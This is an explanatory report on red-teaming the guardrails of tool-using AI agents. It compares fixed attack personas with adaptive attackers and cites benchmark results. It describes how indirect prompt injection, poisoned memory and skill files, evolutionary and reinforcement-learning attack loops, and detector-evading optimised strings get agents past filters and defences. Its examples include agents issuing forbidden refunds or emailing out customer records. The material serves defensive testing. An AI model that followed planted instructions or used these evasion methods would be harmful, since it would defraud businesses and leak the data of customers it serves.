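# Fixed attack personas and adaptive attackers in testing the guardrails of AI agents

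## How agent guardrails work and how they are tested

A tool-using agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions such as sending email or issuing refunds. Companies use these agents for customer service, scheduling, coding and office work. An agent with access to a company's systems can do harm that a plain chatbot cannot, such as paying out money, deleting files or sending private records to a stranger. Developers therefore add guardrails, meaning any mechanism meant to stop an agent from taking a forbidden action.

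Teams test guardrails by attacking their own agents before outsiders do, a practice known as red teaming. They often use a fixed set of hand-written attack personas, such as an angry customer or someone posing as an administrator. Each persona has a role, a goal, and tactics or lines that do not change in response to the guardrail. Real attackers can watch what happens and try something else, so it is unclear how much a fixed set reveals about the ways guardrails fail.

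### The tool-calling loop

An imaginary online shop has a customer-service agent with four tools for reading support tickets, looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending email. Shop policy allows refunds only for goods that arrived damaged or never arrived, and the agent may refund at most $100 at a time. Two guardrails surround the model. A text filter scores incoming text for signs of an attack, and a refund rule, written in a few lines of ordinary code, blocks any single refund above $100.

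Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The software that runs the agent sends the model one block of text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, here the order lookup and an order number. The software, rather than the model, runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which may then call the refund tool and then the email tool before writing a reply. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this cycle as reasoning, action and observation. According to *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, the cycle stops when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses.

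The weak point is that the model reads all its input as a single block of text. Hofer and colleagues explain that only special markers separate the system prompt, the user's request and tool output, and nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart. The model processes a sentence in a delivery note the same way as one from the shop's developers, and because it is trained to follow instructions, it may follow either.

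### Where the attacker stands

Dehghantanha distinguishes five classes of adversary, including insiders and compromised suppliers. Guardrail tests mostly cover two attacker positions. One is that of a malicious user, who talks to the agent directly, as any customer could. With the refund agent, this user opens a chat and asks for money the shop does not owe, using lies, pressure, or text designed to override the system prompt.

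In the other position, the attacker writes content that the agent will read later. For example, an outsider files a support ticket with instructions buried in it. The next morning, an unsuspecting support employee asks the agent to summarise the queue, and the agent reads the ticket and emails customer records to the outsider. This is called indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a safety report published with the model) that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), a test of agents connected to business software, lists support tickets, calendar invitations, shared documents and customer notes among the places where an attacker can leave text.

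A ticket is the user's own message if the customer is talking to the agent, but third-party content if an employee has asked the agent to work through a queue. The difference matters because much research on injection assumes an honest user. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, for example, treat the user as trusted and draw the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. An agent that serves the public cannot rely on that assumption. If the user requests a theft, a guardrail that checks whether each action matches the user's request is of little help.

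### Four families of guardrail

Ma and colleagues sort guardrails into prompt-level, filter-based and system-level designs, and split the methods that train the model between two of these categories. Training is easier to understand as a separate category, because a company that rents a model from a developer usually cannot change how it was trained.

**Instructions in the prompt** change what surrounds the incoming text but not the text itself. The shop's system prompt might state the refund policy and forbid exceptions. To defend against injection, developers can wrap each tool result in delimiters and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them, or repeat the user's request after each tool call. These measures are easy to add, but they work only if the model complies.

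**Training** is meant to build the same priorities into the model. In the instruction hierarchy method, developers fine-tune the model to prioritize the system prompt over the user, and the user over tool output. Another method, StruQ, encodes instructions and data separately in the model's input.

**Filters** classify text. Ma and colleagues ran three small classifiers that scored each sentence of a tool result, and suspicious sentences were deleted before the agent read the rest. The filter that Dingeto and Leeney built has only 142 million parameters and takes about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so it can run at every turn of the agent's loop. Anthropic pairs probes that inspect incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls, and *StepGuard* (2026) likewise places a guard model just before a tool executes. Filters can both miss attacks and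 flag harmless text. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, two of the three classifiers reduced the agent's success on attack-free tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

**System-level rules** limit which tool calls can go through, whatever the text looked like. The $100 refund cap is one of the simplest. Progent, a more elaborate design, derives a policy from the user's request and checks each call against it. ROPE, also more elaborate, traces where each sensitive argument came from and blocks the call if the value originated in untrusted content, so an account number planted in a ticket should not become the destination of a payment. Such rules do not have to recognise an attack, but somebody has to specify correctly what the agent may do. The shop's cap, for example, blocks a $240 refund to a customer who is lying but still allows a $90 one.

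### A fixed-persona test from script to verdict

A tester at the shop writes a persona called the impatient customer. Its role is the buyer of a $240 coffee machine, and its goal is a refund that policy forbids because the order record shows that the machine arrived in good condition. The script has five messages: a polite complaint, a demand for the full price, an appeal to a promise that another employee supposedly made, a threat of bad reviews, and a request for $90 as a goodwill gesture. Before running the test, the tester decides that the attack succeeds if the refund ledger shows any payment on this order.

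The test runs on a copy of the system with invented customers and no real money. A program sends the opening complaint, the filter scores it as harmless, and the agent looks up the order and asks for a photograph of the damage. The program has no reply to this request, so it sends the demand for the full price, which the agent declines. After the program appeals to the colleague's promise, the agent gives in and calls the refund tool for $240, but the refund rule blocks the call. The threat has no effect. The refund rule would have allowed the request for $90, but this time the model declines it, citing the policy. The ledger shows no refunds, so the system passes the test.

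Unlike the ledger, the log of tool calls shows that the filter never triggered, the model complied with the attacker once, and a few lines of code prevented the loss, so a careful tester keeps it. The tester also runs a companion script in which an honest customer is owed $40, because an agent that refuses everyone would pass every attack test. Dingeto and Leeney's scoring accounts for this by requiring that the attack fail and the legitimate task get done.

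A ledger can show whether an agent issued a refund. Other outcomes, such as an email that hints at another customer's address, require judgment, and testers increasingly use a language model to judge them. The judge in *AgentRedBench* classifies each run as success, partial or fail. When Dingeto and Leeney had a second model re-judge 178 attempts, the two verdicts on whether harm had occurred matched in 92.1% of them. That is decent agreement, but if only a few percent of attacks succeed, a judge's errors could outnumber the real successes.

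### Counting successes

Testers summarise many such runs as an attack success rate, which has two common meanings, and Anthropic reports both. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario is one situation with one forbidden goal, like the coffee machine, and the attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets at each scenario.

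Suppose the shop tests ten scenarios with 20 attempts each, and six of the 200 attempts succeed. The attempt-level rate is 3% regardless of where the successes fall. If all six are in the coffee-machine scenario, the scenario-level rate is 10%; if they are in six different scenarios, it is 60%. The shop's repair work would be very different in these two cases.

An attacker with more attempts is more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 3%, that is about 46% for 20 attempts and more than 99% for 200. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, though, as published figures show. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Claude Fable 5.1 with the injection probes switched off. (A separate safety classifier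 diverted most of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.) The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and in 31 of the 40 scenarios. At that rate, it would have broken practically every scenario if all had been equally easy. It never succeeded in nine of them, so the successes must have been concentrated in the rest.

Against GPT-5, the strongest automated attack that Hofer and colleagues tried had an attempt-level success rate of 4.7%, yet it succeeded at least once in 30% of the test cases across only four independent attempts to craft an injection. A team that runs each persona once per scenario gets the same number for both rates and cannot tell how much of a pass was luck.

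### AgentDojo, the common test bed

Much of the public evidence comes from shared benchmarks, because few companies publish attacks on their own customer-service systems. The usual benchmark for indirect prompt injection is AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces with working tools. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers. Meta used it to test its own filters, which cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat (2026).

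The original version has four suites. Each contains user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. The security cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same suite.

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
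| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to Hofer and colleagues. In a typical banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker controls text in a document the agent will read and wants the agent to send money to another account. After the run, a short program checks whether the transfer happened in the simulated bank. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They also measure how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

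AgentDojo's standard attack is a hand-written template known as the "important message" injection. It is written to look like a note from the user, with the model addressed by name and instructed to do the attacker's task before the original one. In 2024, the template succeeded in 57.7% of cases on GPT-4o, while three plainer wordings of the same goals each succeeded in less than 6%. On the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, however, Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.3% for the template with no added guardrail.

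AgentDojo covers only half of the imaginary shop's problem. Its users are always innocent, so none of them is like the impatient customer. Its results apply to the tickets and order notes the agent reads, and much less to what customers type in the chat window.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test sends the same stored attacks to every system. Examples are the five-line coffee-machine script and AgentDojo run with its standard injection. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the guarded agent responded or on what the attacker knows about the guardrail.

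The same benchmark can be used to test both fixed and adaptive attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, and said they did not intend it to be a fixed list. Ma and colleagues use its built-in injection as their static baseline, then have a language model rewrite the injection over six rounds. The only feedback the model receives is how often each version worked.

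Many tests fall between fixed and adaptive attacks. Anthropic generated the attacks for its browser test by interacting with Claude Opus 4.7, then applied them unchanged to later models, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Dingeto and Leeney write new attack text for every run and allow up to five attempts, with feedback from the judge after each failure. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a case as broken if any of several stock injections succeeds, which approximates an attacker who always picks the best item from a short list. To interpret any of these results, a reader needs to know what the attacker could see, when the attack last changed and how many attempts the attacker had.

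Developers do not yet report their test results in a common format. VentureBeat compared two reports from spring 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Anthropic reported that professional red-teamers who adapted their attacks as they went succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser with its safeguards off. The two results are not directly comparable, even if the OpenAI score is converted to a failure rate of 3.7%, because the attackers, the tools under attack and the safeguards all differ.

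## The case for fixed personas

With a fixed persona, every system faces the same attacker, which removes one of the differences that make such reports hard to compare. Fixed personas also cost little to run and are easy to read, and some real attackers behave much like them. The extent of these advantages depends on what a persona's author writes down and how much its author leaves to a machine.

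### The parts of a persona

The impatient customer in the coffee-machine test had a role, a goal and five lines. That is enough to run a test, but it leaves out what the attacker knows and what the attacker can reach. A fuller persona for the same shop might look like this:

| Part | The false supervisor |
|---|---|
| Role | A customer who claims to be a shift supervisor at the shop |
| Goal | A refund for a $90 kettle that arrived in good condition |
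| Knowledge | The order number and the published refund policy, but not the $100 cap or the text filter |
| Access | The customer chat window only |
| Tactics | Claim authority, then plead urgency, then offer to take the blame |
| Stopping point | A payment appears in the refund ledger, the agent hands over to a person, or six messages have gone out |

These entries determine which guardrails the test can exercise. The kettle costs less than $100, so the refund rule will not stop the attack, and only the model and the filter can. The attacker has only the chat window, so the test does not cover instructions planted in a support ticket. An author who had not read the shop's policy might have picked a more expensive item and tested little except the cap.

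Testers provide similar information when they use simulation tools. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has fields for the type of risk, the attacker's goal and an observable condition that counts as success. In AWS's *User simulation*, the tester provides a goal, a context containing whatever the simulated person should know, and optional traits such as expertise or patience. In Google's *User Simulation*, a conversation plan specifies what the user must do, and a separate persona, such as a novice, determines how the user phrases requests and reacts to answers.

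AWS and Google designed these features mainly to imitate ordinary users. One of AWS's examples is a frustrated customer who wants a replacement for a new laptop with a cracked screen. A tester can turn such a customer into an attacker by changing the goal to something policy forbids, but the stopping condition then needs more care. An AWS conversation ends when the simulated user decides it has achieved its goal, reaches the turn limit (ten by default), or produces no message. A simulated attacker might end the conversation when the agent has only promised a refund, so checking the ledger is a safer way to tell whether the attack succeeded.

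### Three degrees of fixity

In the strictest form of a fixed persona, the tester writes every message in advance. Over six messages, the false supervisor asks about the order, mentions being a supervisor, requests the refund, adds that someone is waiting, offers to take responsibility and repeats the request. As with the impatient customer, the program sends the messages in sequence whatever the agent replies, so if the agent asks for a staff number, the conversation stops making sense.

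Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* describes five built-in strategies, two of which are published attacks that send fixed templates and need no second model to write the attack. One of the two has five versions of its template. It tries them in turn from the same starting state and stops at the first that works. *Red Team Strategies*, from the open-source testing tool Promptfoo, also has a category for static, single-message attacks.

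In a looser form, the tester gives a language model an opening message and the contents of the table above, and the model writes the rest of the supervisor's messages. If the agent asks for a staff number, the model can invent one or make an excuse, but the role, goal and tactics stay as written. AWS's simulated users and the template-driven attacker in Strands Agents work this way. Promptfoo's *Mischievous User Strategy* is a ready-made version that simulates a user who plays subtle games with the agent over a set number of turns.

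An attacker with a fixed brief differs only slightly from an adaptive one, because a model that rewords a request after a refusal is already reacting to the guardrail. The persona counts as fixed only if the model is limited to the tactics listed in the brief. GOAT, another Strands strategy, is clearly adaptive, since its attacker model picks from seven techniques at every turn based on the agent's last reply.

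A script with branches falls between these forms. For example, the program might send a prepared excuse if the agent asks for a staff number, send the plea of urgency if the agent declines and cites the policy, and end the test if the agent offers to fetch a colleague. The tester writes every path before the test starts, so a reviewer can read them all. The conversation stays coherent as long as the agent does something the tester foresaw.

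A tester can mix all three forms in LangWatch's *Scripted Simulations*, part of a commercial toolkit for testing agents. One script can contain exact user messages, turns that a simulated user generates, and functions that determine the next step from the agent's last reply. LangWatch advises against scripting every message on both sides because it considers that too rigid. It prefers a few set lines with free conversation between them.

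### Comparing, reproducing, paying and reviewing

If the shop rewrites its system prompt, it can check whether the agent has become easier to cheat by running the same twenty personas against the old and new versions. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* recommends re-running the same attacks after a change to a prompt or tool, and Databricks' *Conversation simulation* offers consistent goals and personas for comparing versions of an agent. If the personas' lines are scripted word for word, the attacker says the same things in both tests, so any difference in outcome comes from the new prompt or from randomness in the agent's replies.

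However, sending the same scripted messages to two versions of an agent does not guarantee that both face the same pressure. If only the new version asks for a photograph, the remaining messages may suit one conversation and sound absurd in the other. A model playing a fixed brief handles such a request better, but its wording varies from run to run. AWS does not let testers specify an expected reply for each turn of a simulated conversation, since nobody knows in advance how it will go, so they have to write checks on the outcome instead.

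Fixed scripts also help with diagnosis. If the false supervisor gets the refund, an engineer can resend the six messages, removing one at a time to see which ones matter. The agent may not fail on every run, so each version of the script needs several repeats. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* describes a support agent that called the refund tool without first confirming who owned the account. The team fixes the fault and adds a small test that fails if the agent ever calls the tool without that check again. Promptfoo recommends generated attacks for the earlier, broad search, so its example supports using fixed tests to record known failures more than to discover new ones.

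Scripts save money because they don't need a second model to write the attack. Strands Agents describes its scripted attacks as typically the cheapest per attempt, although a judge model must still score the result. Scripts also avoid refusals. A safety-trained model asked to play a thief may refuse, and if its refusal goes to the agent as the next message, the agent will answer harmlessly and appear to have resisted an attack. Strands Agents therefore checks each message from an attacker model and normally records a refusal as an error instead of a successful defence. AWS's simulator takes a missing message to mean that the user has reached the goal, so a team that uses it for attacks should check for itself whether the attacker model refused.

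Finally, people who know the business can review a set of personas without knowing how language models work. A support manager could point out that real supervisors never use the customer chat, or that most impostors pretend to be couriers. There is little evidence for this advantage. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), 11 people wrote personas for an automated attacker, and all of them found it a natural way to contribute. But all 11 already evaluated or red-teamed AI systems in industry, so the study does not show how well a support manager would do.

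The same study gives a reason to have someone review the set of personas. Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona about themselves. These personas usually included hobbies and personal background, while the participants' third-person personas had more expertise and concrete skills. Participants were also more reluctant to push toward harmful content when they wrote in the first person. A team that asks its staff to imagine themselves as attackers may therefore end up with personas whose attacks are rather mild.

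### The attacker who reuses one template

Fixed attacks can be realistic because some attackers, unlike a determined one, have little reason to change approach after a failure. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in its study of attacks that lie dormant in an agent's stored information. It treats a reusable template as representing an attacker who can spread the same instruction across many tool results with little effort per victim. Such an attacker can tolerate a low success rate because each extra attempt takes almost no effort.

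In a Sleeper Attack, the agent reads hostile text during one request and keeps it in the conversation history, a memory store or a file of reusable skills. The harm comes later, when the user makes an ordinary request. For example, the agent might save a false product number and then delete the wrong product when the user asks it to remove a discontinued one.

Li and colleagues wrote a template for each combination of attack type and storage place. They refined each template on a separate model for at most three rounds, using no more than five cases for improvement and five for validation. They then froze the wording and ran it on seven agent models across a benchmark of 1,896 cases. They used hard-coded rules to judge from the tool calls and their arguments whether each attack had succeeded.

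The frozen templates exposed many failures. Averaged over the three storage places, attacks that corrupted a saved fact succeeded in 56.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% when the hostile text had to take effect within a single request. For planted instructions, the rates were 32.9% and 8.8%. One of the seven models, Llama 3.3, dates from 2024. Because the wording was the same for every model, the models could also be compared. Within a single request, planted instructions succeeded in 6.2% of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17.9% of those on DeepSeek-R1. When the instructions were in a skill file, Gemini did worse, with 92.6% of attacks succeeding against 57.4% for DeepSeek-R1.

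These tool-using agents failed under unchanging attacks, which is good evidence that a fixed set can be worth running. The failures do not show how much a fixed set misses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rates describe these particular templates and that an adaptive search could give different results.

The low-effort argument also fits some attacker positions better than others. Someone who sends the same poisoned email to a thousand companies may never see how any of their agents responded. A dishonest customer in the shop's chat window sees each refusal immediately and can easily rephrase the request. The argument therefore supports fixed text in support tickets more strongly than it does the false supervisor's six unchanging lines.

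### Experiments with personas

In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a persona makes an automated attacker more effective. They started from RainbowPlus, a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites harmful requests using a list of risk categories and attack styles, and added a persona to the rewriting instructions. Four of the personas were hand-written. The political strategist and historical revisionist were meant as expert red-teamers, and the stay-at-home mother and yoga instructor were meant as ordinary users.

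In other conditions, a model generated a persona to suit each request. A judge model scored the new persona and the current one for fit, and the program kept the higher-scoring one, or the new one if they tied. All conditions started from the same requests, up to 150 from the public HarmBench collection.

In the 2025 experiment, which used 2,000 rewritten prompts per condition, RainbowPlus succeeded in 11% of attempts on its own, 28% with the historical revisionist persona and 23% with the generated expert personas. These results are now dated because the only target was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o also wrote and judged the attacks.

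The 2026 version covered six models, four from 2024 and two from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The table gives averages over all six. An attempt counts as a success if it drew an unsafe answer. The diversity score is one minus a measure of how many words the prompts share, so a higher score means more varied wording.

| Condition | Attempts that succeeded | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
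| RainbowPlus without a persona | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Hand-written: historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Hand-written: political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Hand-written: stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Hand-written: yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The best hand-written persona succeeded more often than the generated ones, which produced more varied prompts. But a team would not have known beforehand which persona to write. The strategist did slightly worse than the generated experts, and both hand-written ordinary users did worse than using no persona.

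The revisionist persona did well because it moved harmful requests into earlier historical periods, a tactic an author could give to almost any persona. Deng and colleagues suggest that motives and skills raise the success rate, while demographic details add variety. This is little more than a reasonable guess, because it rests on only four hand-written personas. They also caution that the personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of real human experience.

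In these experiments, only the persona's description was fixed, and a model rewrote the prompts throughout. The experiments tested two ways of choosing a persona for an automated search, so they do not show how well a script of unchanging prompts would do compared with an adaptive attacker.

Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) used only generated personas in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*. Their baseline was Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an existing program in which an attacker model proposes variations on a prompt and an evaluator model scores the target's answers from 0 to 10. The program carries the ten best prompts into the next round, for up to ten rounds. The new method creates six personas, rewrites the harmful goal to fit each one and gives each two attack strategies, such as role-play or persuasion, with examples. It then runs six searches in parallel.

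The test used 50 harmful goals against GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from 2025. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, the share of goals on which the search succeeded at least once rose from 57.7% to 97.3%. With four other attacker models, it rose by between 6 and 57 percentage points. The average number of queries per goal also rose, from 56 to 90 with Llama and from 37 to 169 with a smaller model, Granite 3.3 8B, so part of the gain may come from trying more often.

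The personas also produced more ways of reaching each goal. With Llama, working prompts per goal rose from 0.72 to 2.98. The baseline had relied heavily on role-play, whereas the new method's successes were spread more evenly across tactics. Prompts for the same goal shared few words, scoring 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale where zero means no overlap.

Morasso and colleagues then tested personas and strategy examples separately. Strategy examples without personas accounted for 34.7 of the 39.6 points that Llama gained. Personas without strategy examples mainly increased the number of working prompts, by 1.42 per goal. These results agree with the revisionist's success in the other experiment and suggest that the tactics row of a persona deserves more work than the biography. Since Morasso and colleagues had no hand-written personas to compare, their results cannot show whether generated ones are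 better.

Both projects targeted chat models and counted an attack as successful if the model wrote something harmful, whereas the refund agent's attacker wants an action. A persona might persuade the model to promise a refund without calling the refund tool, or to make a call that the refund rule then blocks. A refund request is also ordinary text, unlike a request for weapon instructions, so training against harmful content may do little to make the model refuse it. The historical revisionist persona may not be a good choice for testing a shop. Morasso and colleagues leave attackers that are themselves agents, or that work over several turns, to future research.

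### Repeatability with an adaptive attacker

Adaptive attackers are usually criticized for doing something different every time, which makes two tests hard to compare. A team can reduce this problem by keeping the attacker model and its instructions under version control, fixing the attempt budget, running the attack with several random seeds, and reporting the average and the spread. It can also save the transcript of any successful attack and send the attacker's lines again as a script, which recovers much of the diagnostic value of a fixed persona.

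LangWatch's *Red Teaming* has most of the necessary controls. The tester sets a hard limit on turns, and turns the attacker takes back after a refusal still count toward it. The tester can supply a fixed attack plan or switch off the scoring that lets the attacker adapt. LangWatch recommends 50 turns for every test, with scoring off for quick checks on each code change and full adaptation for overnight runs.

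Morasso and colleagues show that such results can be stable. They ran each search three times with the same settings. With personas, the standard deviation of the success rate was at most 1.2 percentage points for every attacker model, while without personas it reached 5.7 points for one attacker. The low deviation with personas is less impressive than it looks, because rates close to 100% have little room to vary.

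Repeatability is therefore a weaker argument for fixed personas than it first appears, and cost is a better one. Suppose a new guardrail halves a five-message script's success rate from 10% to 5%. To detect that change reliably (at 5% significance and 80% power), the shop needs about 430 independent runs of each version, or 2,150 messages per version. If the guardrail instead halves an adaptive attacker's success rate from 40% to 20%, about 80 runs of each version are enough. At 50 turns per run, however, that is up to 4,000 turns per version, and the shop has to pay for a model to write every one. The script is still cheaper, but by much less than the price of a single run suggests.

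## The case for attackers that adapt

The coffee-machine test shows what the shop might gain from the extra cost of an adaptive attacker. The agent gave in when the attacker cited a colleague's promise, and only the $100 cap stopped the refund. The later request for $90 was within the cap, but it appealed to goodwill, and the model declined. If the agent had mentioned that it could not refund such a large sum, an attentive thief would have cited the colleague's promise again and asked for $90. The script tried the promise and the smaller sum only separately, so the system passed.

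### The attacker moves last

The shop must choose its guardrails before it knows who will attack them. An attacker can then study the filter and the cap and choose the attack they handle worst. Computer security researchers therefore judge a defence by how well it withstands the strongest attacker who knows how it works, a principle usually traced to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences for language models should meet the same standard. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

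Researchers had already learned this lesson from image classifiers. For years they published defences against adversarial examples, images altered to make a classifier err, and other researchers kept breaking those defences with variants of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested worse now than image-classifier defences were a decade ago, because many developers test only against published attacks that worked on earlier models. If a developer also built the defence with those attacks in mind, a low attack success rate may show only that the defence handles those examples.

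Under the standard, the attacker also has a large computing budget. Some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but Nasr and colleagues do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. This is a demanding test for a shop, because a thief who spent $200 on computing to win one $90 refund would lose money. The thief would profit, however, if the same message then worked on hundreds of orders.

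### One loop, three kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as versions of one loop. Suppose an outsider wants the shop's agent to email out a customer's record when an employee asks for a summary of the ticket queue. The attacker writes a ticket and has a copy of the agent read the queue with that ticket in it. It scores the result, giving more credit if the agent started looking up customer records than if it ignored the ticket. It then updates its pool of attempts or its method and writes another ticket.

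In the simplest adaptive attack, a language model reads the goal, its earlier tickets and the agent's responses, then writes a new ticket. The model's weights stay the same, so everything it learns is in its prompt. The rewriting attack in *AutoDojo* works this way. So does Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the baseline that Morasso and colleagues used. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed this attack 250 attempts per scenario.

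An evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a controller selects some high-scoring attempts and some random ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives these with their scores and the agent's responses, and generates eight new candidates. The program runs each candidate, a second model rates the attack's progress from 1 to 10, and the controller stores the best ones in a grid sorted by length and diversity. Each cell holds only one attack, so near-copies of a single success cannot fill the population. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, or 100 rounds of eight.

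With reinforcement learning, the attacker model's weights change too. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker five tries per session, showed it the response and score after each, and counted the best score as the session's result. They ran 32 sessions for each sample and updated the model with a method called GRPO, which compares each result with the others in its group. If *r* is a session's reward, *μ* the group's mean and *σ* its standard deviation, the session's advantage is

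*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0, and four of the 32 sessions succeed. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training then makes the text of the successful sessions more likely. If all 32 sessions fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing, which is why partial scores help. They also help an evolutionary search, which would otherwise proceed at random until its first success.

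However, partial scores can mislead the attacker. Against StruQ, which separates instructions from data, the attacker trained with reinforcement learning raised its score by repeating a string many times, but the higher score was not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. The shop could use a model's rating to guide the search but still use the ledger to decide whether an attack succeeded.

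### Learning from responses and knowing the design

"Adaptive" has two easily confused meanings. As He and colleagues point out, machine-learning researchers usually mean that the attacker knows the defence, while security researchers usually mean that the attacker refines an attack through repeated contact with the target. An engineer who has read the shop's refund code is adaptive in the first sense, and might write a successful message on the first try. A customer who knows nothing about the code but keeps rephrasing a request until one version works is adaptive in the second sense.

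When Nasr and colleagues attacked the defence MELON, their success came more from trial and error than from knowledge of its design. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text, so MELON flags it. On Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, a search with no knowledge of MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios. Giving the attacker the MELON paper and implementation details raised the rate by 19 percentage points to 95%, because the attacker learned to write instructions that applied only during the normal run.

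Knowledge made a bigger difference in Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences: three detectors, four changes to the model's input, and one form of training. Their attacker had full access to the agent's weights, the defence and every prompt. It added a string to the planted instruction and adjusted the string, token by token, to make the agent more likely to call the attacker's tool. To get past a detector as well, it minimised a combined loss,

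*L* = *α* · *L*(attack) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(detect)

The first term falls as the agent becomes more likely to make the call, and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless. *α* sets the balance between them. When the agent and detector split text into tokens differently, the attacker optimized one term at a time.

Zhan and colleagues tested defences on two agents, one running on Vicuna-7B and the other on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions. Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defence they tested on each agent. A trained detector that had caught 61% of the plain injections caught 1% of the adaptive ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama. The results are dated, because both models are from before 2025.

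Without any defence, the plain injections had succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. It would be misleading to compare those rates directly with the fitted attacks, because an optimised string can make an injection stronger even when there is no defence to evade. A fairer comparison is between strings optimised against an undefended agent and strings fitted to the defence:

| Defence and agent | String optimised without the defence | String fitted to the defence |
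|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama | 8% | 54% |

A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish that token-by-token optimisation tends to produce. Zhan and colleagues therefore switched to a method that produces more readable strings. A language model that writes fluent tickets would have produced readable text from the start, which may be one reason why knowledge mattered less against MELON.

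The study has other limits. The attacker optimised only the agent's first action, so the optimised strings helped much less with the second step of a data theft, in which the agent sends the stolen data away. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone and did not measure how it affected ordinary tasks. The attack also required the model's weights, which few outsiders have for a shop's agent.

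Coding assistants make it easier to learn how a guardrail's code works. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences (DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT), found hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks in ordinary language. Attack success rates rose by as much as 50–60%. Guardrails with private code would be harder to attack this way, but many filters are open source, and anyone can give their code to an assistant.

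An assistant can also generate, test and refine injections itself. Guy (2026), in *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow*, used OpenAI's Codex to do this against an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. In *IterInject* (2026), a feedback-guided attacker fully succeeded against Claude Code on five of nine targets, compared with one for a disguised injection written in a single try. It succeeded on all three targets that involved obtaining information and on two of three that involved temporary actions, such as running a command, but never fully succeeded in changing files. Nine targets are too few for a precise rate, but the pattern suggests that feedback helped most where the harm was least serious.

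### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, choosing the method they thought most likely to work against each. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

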